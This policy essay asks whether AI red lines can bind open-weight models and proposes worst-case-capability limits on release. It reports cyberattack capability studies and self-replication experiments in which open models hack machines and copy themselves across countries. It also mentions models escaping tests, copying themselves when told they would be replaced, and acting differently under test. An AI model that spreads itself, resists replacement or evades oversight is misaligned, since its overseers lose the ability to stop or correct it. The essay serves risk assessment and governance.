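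The looser reading is more useful for open models because it covers the people most likely to download a model to attack someone. It still leaves out attacks in which the person does part of the work. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported such a case. According to the summary in its *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 took security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The victim would need to click only once. A criminal would still have to find victims and get them to click, so a model that can do only this much does not execute an attack autonomously, but the losses could be as large as those from an attack that the red line forbids.

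Removing the word "autonomously" would close that gap, but the ban would then cover any system able to help with serious cyberattacks, which includes almost any good programming assistant.

### How far open models trail in hacking

Two organizations have estimated how long it takes open models to reach the hacking ability of closed ones. Both use the same basic method. They find the closed model whose scores an open model matches, and count the months between the two:

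lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it matches

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring more than ten years' experience. It also tested them on simulated company networks. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months, using its own index of cyber capability.

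| Test | Open-weight model | Level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models at the time | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates come from different tests and models, so they are compatible, and the higher figure in October doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer. AISI's estimate can be compared with its own earlier measurements, which found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI considers its simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

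A lag measures how much time defenders have, not how dangerous the open models are in absolute terms. The best public evidence of that danger from the summer of 2026 concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. The British and American institutes tested it together and published their findings on 23 July, days before its weights were due to become public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5.

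The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks "when directed to do so" and given a way in. Because a person directs the model, this finding fits only the looser reading of the red line. On that reading, an open-weight developer had published a model with at least the beginnings of the forbidden ability.

It is hard to judge how close Kimi K3 came to the red line. The simulated network was deliberately built with an attack path and has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The test also doesn't measure financial losses, while the red line covers only attacks that cause serious losses or equivalent harm. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code it chose. The best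 closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

### Why hacking skill comes with programming skill

To keep an open model from crossing the red line on cyberattacks, a developer would have to limit its hacking skill without harming its ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing security material from the later training, but the model kept most of the skill.

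Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, ignored hints or dropped promising approaches too early. They found few gaps in its knowledge of security. The same faults would hold back any long programming job, and developers are trying to fix them because customers want agents that can finish their work. Progress on ordinary software tasks will therefore tend to make models better at hacking too, even if nobody trains them for it.

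Refusals face a similar difficulty. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty requests CAISI gave it with an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws without a stated bad purpose. Security teams build such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that always refused would be of little use to them. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are and allow the work for some of them. Even an unmodified open model can base its refusals only on the text of the request.

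In 2025 OpenAI could truthfully say that gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints, but Moonshot couldn't have said that about Kimi K3. Moonshot could truthfully have promised that Kimi K3 was less capable than the best closed models, but such a promise allows more danger as those models improve. AISI said that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. At AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months, open models would reach that level between August and November 2026, though AISI cautioned that the estimate can't be used to predict whether they will repeat the jump.

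The comparison with closed models also leaves out safeguards and price. A criminal using an equally capable closed model has to get past its filters and account checks, while AISI found that the open models' safeguards were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. At the developers' advertised rates, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

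### Self-replication: whose approval counts

Under the Beijing red line on self-replication, no system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. For a closed model, the approver is fairly clearly the developer, who holds the only weights, so a copy the developer didn't authorize is a theft or an escape. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can approve. A user who tells the model to spread to as many machines as possible has explicitly approved the copying, so it would seem to comply with the red line.

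The words "and assistance" make the red line stricter. A model that carries on alone after a single instruction has approval but no assistance, so on a literal reading it has the forbidden ability whatever the instruction said. That reading fits the line's aim of keeping people necessary to the process. It also makes the user's approval irrelevant, so the line becomes a limit on capability.

Another solution would be to require approval from the owner of the machine that receives the copy. A downloader can give that approval for their own computers but not for anyone else's. The red line would then forbid a model from spreading through other people's systems, which is the case people fear most, but would let a company have an agent install more copies of itself on the company's servers. It would still be a rule about behavior, and the developer of an open model could not enforce it.

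### What the replication tests found

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran an early test of self-replication in open models (*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, 2024). They connected Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, to a program that let each model enter commands, then told each to replicate itself on the same machine. Neither model refused in any trial. Qwen produced a separate, working copy in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

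The paper's title overstates what the trials established. The models had full access to the machine and copied their own files within it, which a system administrator would consider routine. In a further trial, a model copied itself before a shutdown, but only because the researchers had inserted code instructing it to. The trials showed that the models could copy themselves when instructed, but not whether they would do so otherwise. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found the same ability in 11 of 32 systems and also reported cases in which a system copied itself out without an explicit instruction.

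Spreading to other people's machines is much harder. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, divides the job into obtaining resources, taking the model's weights from the developer, running them on new machines and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half of the tasks in 15 of the 20 task groups. RepliBench scored the tasks separately, so a model could do well without being able to carry out all the steps in sequence. Success on AISI's simplified tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

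In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research tested hacking and self-replication together, using a single instruction to tell a model to break into another machine and set up a working copy of itself there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one specialized chip, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 of 47.

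The copies could also repeat the process. In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and did not intervene again. It copied itself to the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India, all within 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, with the last copy ready to continue.

The conditions were favorable. Air and colleagues had rented the machines, equipped each with a suitable chip, given each target a single easy weakness and no defenses, and arranged for every copy to find the next target. On the real internet, a model would have to find poorly protected machines with suitable chips, which most computers lack. The experiment shows that a downloadable model can carry out the whole sequence, but not how far it would get outside the test.

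The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, which lowered its success rate over all runs to 7%. Since a downloader can remove the refusals, its 19% success rate in the runs in which it didn't refuse is a better guide to what the weights can do. Air and colleagues also tested closed models, which had to copy Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4 nine months earlier. If open models follow with roughly the lag measured for hacking, their success rate will keep rising.

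Developers' own safety policies, by contrast, have become less strict about autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

A developer can promise very little about self-replication. The results show that Qwen3.6-27B can replicate itself, at least under easy conditions, so Alibaba can't promise otherwise. Alibaba could test whether the model tries to copy itself when nobody asks, and if it doesn't, report that. But the report would cover only the published version, and someone else could train a modified version to try.

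### Leaving loss of control out of the framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, includes misuse and accidents in its list of risks but omits loss of control, the category to which self-replication usually belongs. The two organizations left it out because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that publishing a model's weights makes loss of control worse than offering the model as a closed service does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

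Whether a model tries to escape depends on how its developer trained it, and publishing the weights does not change that. The models that broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026 were closed. AISI's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves under pressure or when they learned they would be replaced, but the researchers had deliberately set up those situations.

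The reason is much weaker for what happens after a model starts to spread. A closed model has to steal its own weights before it can run anywhere else, which is one of the four parts of self-replication in RepliBench. An open model can skip that part because its weights are already public. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them across, although nobody had suggested it.

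An open model is also harder to stop. Pan and colleagues chose open models for their trials partly because a copy of a closed model's agent program still depends on the developer's server, which the developer can switch off. A copied open model runs without its publisher's server, so the publisher cannot end an incident as OpenAI did in July.

The demand for evidence is also flawed. Developers can't observe open models after release, as the framework itself acknowledges, so the lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than it would be for a closed model.

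Part of the danger is misuse, which the framework does cover. A person who deliberately launches a self-copying agent is misusing the model, and the misuse becomes a loss of control when that person can no longer stop the agent. The tests of 2024 and 2026 established that publishing a model removes one obstacle to replication and the main means of stopping it, though Concordia AI and Z.ai are right that nobody has shown open models to be more likely to start replicating on their own.

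### How far the argument holds for each line

The table applies the first conclusion of the argument, that a behavioral red line does not bind a released model, to the three lines.

| Red line | What the wording leaves open | What a developer could truthfully promise at release | How far the argument holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Whose ability counts, and compared with what | That a stated worst-case attack produced no substantial uplift over a stated baseline | It holds for refusals. Read as a limit on worst-case uplift, the line can still bind the developer at publication |
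| Cyberattacks | Whether an attack that a person orders is autonomous | That the model failed stated attack tests with its refusals removed, if it did | It holds for attacks that a user orders. A capability limit could bind the developer, but might cost the model much of its programming skill |
| Self-replication | Whose approval counts, and for which machines | That the published version did not try to copy itself unprompted in tests | It holds most clearly for copying that a user starts, since the user can supply the approval. For copying that nobody asked for, the developer loses the means to stop it, but there is little evidence of how often it would happen |

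## What a red line looks like when it is written as a limit on release

A release limit would make permission to publish a model's weights depend on the developer's report of how the model performs under attack. The behavioral red line "No AI system may help with X" would become "No one may publish weights whose worst-case capability for X exceeds a threshold."

A behavioral red line can be vague and still serve as a principle, since most people have a fair idea of what helping with a biological weapon means. A release limit needs numbers, because the developer has to know before publication whether a particular model passes. Someone must choose a test for X, decide which score is too high, and decide how much money and skill to assume an attacker has. The assumed budget matters because almost any model looks safe against an attacker with ten dollars and almost none does against one with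 a billion.

### Scoring the weights instead of the service

Let *C* be a score on an agreed test of dangerous capability, where higher means more dangerous, and let *T* be the highest acceptable score. For a closed model *M*, the tester examines the deployed system *S*(*M*), which is the model together with its refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks. The system passes if

*C*(*S*(*M*)) ≤ *T*

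The tester still tries to get past the safeguards, as some customers will, but uses only the means that a customer has.

For an open-weight model, the tester has to consider everything an outsider could do to the weights. Write *a*(*M*) for the model after some modification *a*, and *B* for the attacker's budget. The worst-case capability is the highest score that any affordable modification produces:

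*W*(*M*, *B*) = max *C*(*a*(*M*)), taken over all modifications *a* that cost no more than *B*

The developer may publish the weights if

*W*(*M*, *B*) + *m* ≤ *T*

where *m* is a safety margin.

An attacker can modify an open model in many ways. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, lists fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights, merging with other models, removing parts of the network, and steering, which means pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it runs. Connecting the model to better tools should also count as a modification, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Because an attacker can also use the model as published, the worst-case score is never lower than the published model's score. An attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can, so the worst-case score can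 rise with the budget but never fall.

No tester can try every modification. The tester reports the highest score anyone on the team achieved, and a cleverer attack might score higher. A test can therefore prove that a model exceeds the limit, but not that it stays within it. Simulated attacks come much closer to the worst case than ordinary questions do, but they still give a lower bound on it, not the "tighter upper bounds" that Concordia AI and Z.ai claim. The margin *m* has to cover the unmeasurable gap between the highest score found and the true maximum.

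### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100 on how much they help with building a pathogen, and the government sets the threshold at 50. One model gets four scores.

| Version of the model | Total cost to the attacker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| With its refusals, inside the developer's service | None | 5 |
| Refusals removed | $200 | 38 |
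| Refusals removed, then further training on the subject | $20,000 | 47 |
| Refusals removed, further training, and tools for searching papers and designing DNA | $60,000 | 58 |

As a closed service, the model scores 5 and passes easily. Suppose the developer then wants to publish the weights, and the rule assumes an attacker with $100,000 and adds no safety margin. All four versions are within that attacker's reach and the worst scores 58, so the rule forbids publishing the weights. The two verdicts are consistent because the first is based on the model as the developer serves it, and the second on the worst version the attacker could get from the same weights.

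Removing the refusals accounts for most of the increase but does not take the model over the threshold, so a tester who stopped there would have approved the release. The result depends on how much the rule requires the tester to modify the model, and on two other choices unrelated to the model.

| Attacker's budget | Safety margin | Methods | Worst-case score | Score plus margin | May the developer publish? |
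|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | Today's | 38 | 38 | Yes |
| $30,000 | 0 | Today's | 47 | 47 | Yes |
| $30,000 | 5 | Today's | 47 | 52 | No |
| $100,000 | 0 | Today's | 58 | 58 | No |
| $30,000 | 0 | Next year's, at a third of the cost | 58 | 58 | No, but the weights are already public |

In the last and most troubling row, the developer passed the test with an attack budget of $30,000 and published the weights. A year later, new methods have cut the cost of the $60,000 attack to $20,000, which is within that budget. The weights are the same, but their worst-case score has risen by 11 points. A margin of 11 points would have covered this increase exactly, but it would also have blocked the release. If the model were closed, the developer could respond by tightening its filters.

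Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training data, training methods, the model's design, its use of tools or the form of release. Developers make most of these changes themselves, but outsiders can find better attacks at any time, so the margin has to allow for those attacks in advance. The two organizations also want developers to review periodically whether the threshold is still right, which helps with future models but not with those already released.

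### Which attacker to plan for

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes four levels of attacker. Ordinary users use ready-made tricks to get past a published model's refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's.

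The budget should be that of the best-equipped group that might plausibly share its work, rather than that of a typical criminal, because ordinary users can download a model whose safeguards a professional team has already removed, as Concordia AI and Z.ai point out.

The test also stops being informative above a certain budget. An attacker who could train a comparable model from scratch gains little from the release, and nearly every model would fail a test that assumed such an attacker. The million-dollar budget in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is below that level and is a reasonable value of *B* for the most serious harms. It also makes the test expensive, because a tester has to spend close to a million dollars to find out what an attacker could do with that much.

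### How Concordia AI and Z.ai set the threshold

Their framework is voluntary guidance for developers. Unusually, it comes partly from a company that publishes powerful models. It applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the current frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else who shares a model.

They judge a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where and under what rules people will run the model, and who can oversee it.
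- Threat source: who or what could cause the harm, including attackers, human error and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do for someone who has stripped or modified it.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

Enabling capability corresponds to *W* in the formula, and the part of threat source that concerns attackers corresponds to *B*. Resilience affects the threshold *T*. For example, if every DNA supplier screens its orders, a given amount of help with pathogen design is less dangerous. According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, a release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. They leave this to an overall judgment and provide no calculation.

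Some argue that thresholds should be lower for open weights than for closed models. The developer of a closed model can manage some of the risk by choosing who gets access and monitoring how they use it. Anyone can download open weights and use them in any setting, unmonitored, so a capability that is acceptable in a hosted service may be too dangerous to release openly.

This is sound, but a regulator who both lowered the threshold and scored the worst case could count the loss of refusals twice, since the worst-case score already includes it. A lower threshold is justified only by what that score leaves out, such as the larger number of people who can try and the lack of any means to stop them. A lower threshold also can't replace the worst-case test. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* showed that models of very different ability look almost equally safe while their refusals are intact, so no threshold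 for the published version would separate them reliably.

Concordia AI and Z.ai write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on "the resilience of the receiving society at the time of release". But a public download is available in many societies at once, so a model that is acceptable in a country with universal DNA screening is equally available in one without any. To protect everyone, developers would have to set the limit for the least prepared country, and few would accept that.

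### Red lines, yellow lines and three zones

Concordia AI and Z.ai rely for their thresholds on the earlier *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory and published in July 2026. In that framework, red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines mark early warnings, such as a capability that testers can detect before anyone is harmed. Crossing a yellow line obliges the developer to strengthen its safety and security measures. The red lines cover cyber offense, biological and chemical threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

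For a closed model, the stronger measures are mostly account checks, filters and supervision of customers. Publishing the model's weights ends these measures, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* assigns different consequences to the three zones that the lines create.

In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights in full. A model belongs there only if the risk remains broadly acceptable even when other people modify it, including by uncensoring it or maliciously fine-tuning it. The developer still has to follow basic safety practices, document the model and watch for reports of harm.

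In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take further measures. The developer can open access in stages, restrict it to vetted researchers and auditors, or offer the model as a service while deciding whether to release the weights.

If a model falls in the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release until it has re-evaluated the model. If the developer discovers this only after publication, the only remaining responses are external to the model, such as improving defenses or removing copies from hosting sites.

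The limit on release begins at the yellow line, before the red zone in which the framework calls for suspension. Above the yellow line, a developer following the framework can publish only after showing that enough has changed. This is sensible because release is irreversible, and a developer who waited for proof of an unacceptable outcome would get it too late.

The framework treats loss of control inconsistently. Concordia AI and Z.ai left this risk out of their list, but their description of the red zone includes the loss-of-control red lines from the July document. Taken literally, the red-zone rule bars the release of any model that crosses one of those lines, even though the framework gives developers no method for judging how release would affect the danger. The red-zone rule seems the better guide for self-replication, because publishing a model removes the main means of stopping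 it.

### Between a service and a public download

A developer whose model fails the test for open release can still offer more restricted access instead of keeping the model secret. The worst-case formula applies to every form of access, but the more restricted the access, the smaller the set of modifications it has to cover.

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
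|---|---|---|
| Service for selected users | Write requests | Filter, monitor, and choose or exclude users |
| Service for the public | Write requests | Filter, monitor and close accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train the model on their own examples | Inspect the training, monitor use and withdraw access |
| Download for approved users | Modify the weights in any way | Choose the recipients, but not call copies back |
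| Public download | Modify the weights in any way | Publish corrections and ask hosts to remove copies |

The fourth row is less safe than it appears, because even if the developer vets a laboratory's purpose and security, a single leak makes the approved download public. For a model far above the threshold, the developer would have to judge the security of the least secure recipient as well as its intentions.

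Z.ai used several of these stages in August 2026 for GLM-5.3, citing the risk that people could use the model for harmful as well as beneficial purposes. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.ai then broadened access, including through a programming interface, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. The company's account in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives no threshold that the model had to meet and no finding that would have kept the weights private. The staged release probably gave defenders some chance to prepare, but Epoch AI reported in October that the published model could still turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

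On 31 July 2026, two weeks before Z.ai's statement, the American company Thinking Machines Lab proposed a similar approach after publishing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, recommends that a developer choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports, then use what it learns to decide on the next stage. Some models might never reach the last stage.

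The company's main addition is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model with their own data and methods while the weights stay with the provider. Thinking Machines argues that this keeps most of the benefits of openness. It concedes that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than a service that only answers requests, but considers it less risky than publishing the weights because the provider can monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument is still good for researchers who mainly need to adapt a model. It is weaker for a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside server, or for a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign company.

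Staging a release can't lower the worst-case score of the weights. In the invented example, the model scores 58 whether the developer publishes it in January or in June. A delay helps only if the testers learn that their first score was wrong, or if defenders become strong enough to justify a higher threshold. Thinking Machines emphasizes the second possibility. Defenders with early access can find and patch weaknesses. Those who can fine-tune the model can also build tools from it, as the winning team in a US government cybersecurity contest did with another model. But attackers' methods also improve, which raises the score. Waiting makes release safer if defenders improve faster than attackers, and that may differ between hacking, where a patch can take days, and biology, where new defenses can take years.

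Before releasing Inkling, the company ran its own evaluations, had four outside organizations examine the model, and fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models already gave. In testing gpt-oss, OpenAI had gone further by also training it to get better at biology and hacking. In the worked example, training a model to comply reaches the second row of the first table, and OpenAI's method reaches the rows below it.

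Thinking Machines acknowledges that its proposal is not yet a complete standard for release. It has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3 does not settle these questions either. Both companies have described careful procedures, but these will not limit release until the companies specify what results would stop it.

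### Who would set the threshold, and who would test

At present the developer usually sets the threshold, decides what kind of attacker to assume, runs the attack and judges whether the result is good enough. It also bears the commercial cost if the result is not good enough. Even an honest developer can make choices that favor release at every step, because a slightly smaller attack budget or a slightly less persistent attack would each seem defensible.

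The threshold, the budget and the margin are judgments about how much danger the public should bear, so governments should set them in a binding rule. The testing takes skills that governments mostly lack, but several institutes are building them. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to become public, and a release limit would require developers to wait for a result like theirs before publishing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes that such institutes work with agencies that know the threats in fields such as cyber defense but don't know the models. It also proposes making the conditions for release stricter as models become more advanced.

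A proper test also requires the weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai call for auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal calculations, because an auditor who can only send requests can't simulate an attacker who retrains the model. A company that plans to publish its weights risks less by sharing them with testers than the developer of a closed model does. But if the model fails the test, the testers have a copy of a model that is too dangerous to release, so they need security strong enough to protect it.

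Testing every model this way would be wasteful. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* scales the effort to how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed the best closed models get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Those that match them get standard tests, and those well below them need only a simplified evaluation. The framework cites Paskov and colleagues' *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026) in support of designing tests specifically for open release.

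Proportional testing makes a release limit affordable for universities and small companies, but the closed frontier is a poor standard to test against because it keeps moving. If closed models improve quickly enough, an open model well below them could do more damage than any model of the year before and still get the lightest test. A fixed level of ability would be a better trigger, and the cheap evaluation could be used to find models that come near it.

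### Two errors

A release limit can block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. Changing the threshold or the margin makes one error rarer but the other more common, so reducing both requires a better test.

A dangerous model can pass the tests because the testers are less inventive than the attackers, or because the model performs below its ability. Concordia AI and Z.ai note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Tests can also block a harmless model, because most of them are stand-ins for the real task. For example, a limit based on the computer problems in the novice studies could have blocked models that made little measurable difference in the laboratory trial.

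How strict to be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability, given the test result, that a model is dangerous. Let *H* be the harm that publishing a dangerous model would add, and *L* the loss from withholding a harmless one. Blocking the release has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*). If the harm is 99 times the loss, the government should block any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it is only 4 times the loss, the cutoff is 20%. These ratios are invented, but they show how two people can accept the same test result and disagree about the release. They also show where the dispute over marginal risk enters, since *H* counts only the harm that the release adds.

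The two errors also last for different lengths of time. A government that has blocked a harmless model can test it again in six months and let it through, so *L* is mainly the cost of a delay. A government that has passed a dangerous one can't take it back. The number of releases matters as well. If developers publish 20 models near the threshold in a year, and each has a 2% chance of being dangerous despite passing, the chance that at least one is dangerous is

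1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

assuming that the errors are independent. A 2% error rate sounds low for a single model, but for a harm that must not happen even once, the yearly figure is the relevant one. The other error accumulates too, as researchers and businesses go without models that would have hurt nobody.

### What governments have written about release

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers who publish models, but it sets no score above which they may not publish. The most recent official texts on open models come from China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models.

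On 14 September 2026 the Chinese national standards committee TC260 issued the third version of its AI safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that open models' safety mechanisms can be removed, weakened or bypassed, and that nobody can update or repair all the copies. It also criticizes closed models because their manufacturers design the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. The committee thus accepts much of premises 2, 3 and 5 without treating closed models as the obvious remedy.

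The framework mostly proposes other remedies. According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to work out common rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security duties. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview republished by 华侨网, the interviewer said that the framework draws red lines by naming prohibited conduct in the downloading and use of open models. Those red lines would limit use rather than release. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng added in the same interview that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators can use it to assess companies.

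Chinese officials have so far allowed the release of the strongest open models. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reported that speculation grew in July that safety concerns would lead regulators to stop open releases, but that Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Webster infers from the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider their open distribution an unacceptable risk. That inference may be correct, but it doesn't show whether officials had a threshold in mind or had not set one. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that the government may introduce graded rules, which could be closer to the zones of Concordia AI and Z.ai.

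The draft export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026 deal with release more directly. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Concordia AI wrote in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter that the controls were "not the end of open weight."

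If developers needed an export licence before publishing a model, officials could examine the weights first, as a release limit requires. They could ask for a worst-case test and refuse the licence if the model failed. But export controls are also a tool of economic rivalry, so officials might refuse a harmless model because it is commercially valuable, or approve a dangerous one because it spreads Chinese technology. The exemption also covers anything already public, so a developer that had already published a model would not need a licence for it.

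## Whether it follows that release must be limited

A government that accepts the first conclusion, that behavioral red lines do not bind openly released models, may still decide against limiting release. To reach the second conclusion, that release must be limited, it would also have to accept premise 6, that governments must prevent the harms the red lines describe because punishing people afterward is not enough, and premise 7, that limiting release would prevent those harms without unacceptable downsides. Even if both premises are true, release must be limited only if no other measure would prevent the harms equally well with fewer downsides.

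Premise 6 is hard to dispute for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Critics of release limits mostly attack premise 7. They doubt that a limit would prevent the harms, or they think its drawbacks would be too great.

### If other developers publish anyway

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions would stop capable models from spreading. He told Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that malicious people elsewhere could probably still get comparable models. On this view, a developer that withholds a model changes only who supplies a comparable one. Hall cites a Mozilla report that found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. If every American developer had stopped publishing models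 that month, an attacker could still have downloaded the Chinese model Kimi K3.

The objection is strongest against a limit that one country adopts alone. Red lines are meant to be international, and a limit that both the United States and China enforced would cover most of the developers that matter. China may be moving toward such a limit. The Jamestown Foundation expects graded rules under which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, also thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. Webster notes that when Xi Jinping praised openness in July, he also called for AI to be secure and controllable.

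These are predictions, and China has economic reasons to keep publishing open models. According to Jamestown, they help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers something to design for. Any agreement would have to offer Beijing enough to outweigh these benefits.

Stoica's argument also depends on an equally capable model being available now or soon. The first developer to reach a dangerous level of ability can withhold its model and delay everyone who has no other way to get that ability. According to an article in Just Security, export controls may cause delay but can't determine which country leads in AI. A delay may be enough for safety, depending on who uses the extra time.

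### Who a delay holds back

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates what that time is worth under simplified assumptions. A laboratory has trained a model that is useful for both attack and defense. Three groups want it:

- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, copying a hosted model's abilities or using a foreign release.
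- Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get.
- Defenders are the many separate organizations and software maintainers who protect computer systems, often with little money.

The laboratory can offer the model only through a service, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it immediately with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any.

Commey assumes that while the laboratory withholds the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate *λ*. The chance that a group has one after *t* years is then 1 − *e*^(−*λt*), and the average wait is 1/*λ* years. Publishing immediately gives the model to everyone. The capability that this adds to a group, compared with withholding, is

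*q* × *e*^(−*λt*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. The table applies the formula to Commey's illustrative rates after one year, with *q* = 1 for everyone.

| Group | Rate *λ* | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | About 0% | About 1 |

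The first two rows illustrate Commey's main result. Withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. If defenders find them faster, withholding gives defenders the advantage. When attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publishing adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders.

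The last row is the main reason to hesitate. Opportunistic attackers gain the most from publication because they have no other source, but only until someone else publishes a comparable model. Stoica is therefore right about a model whose equal is already public, but much less so about the first model to reach a new level of capability.

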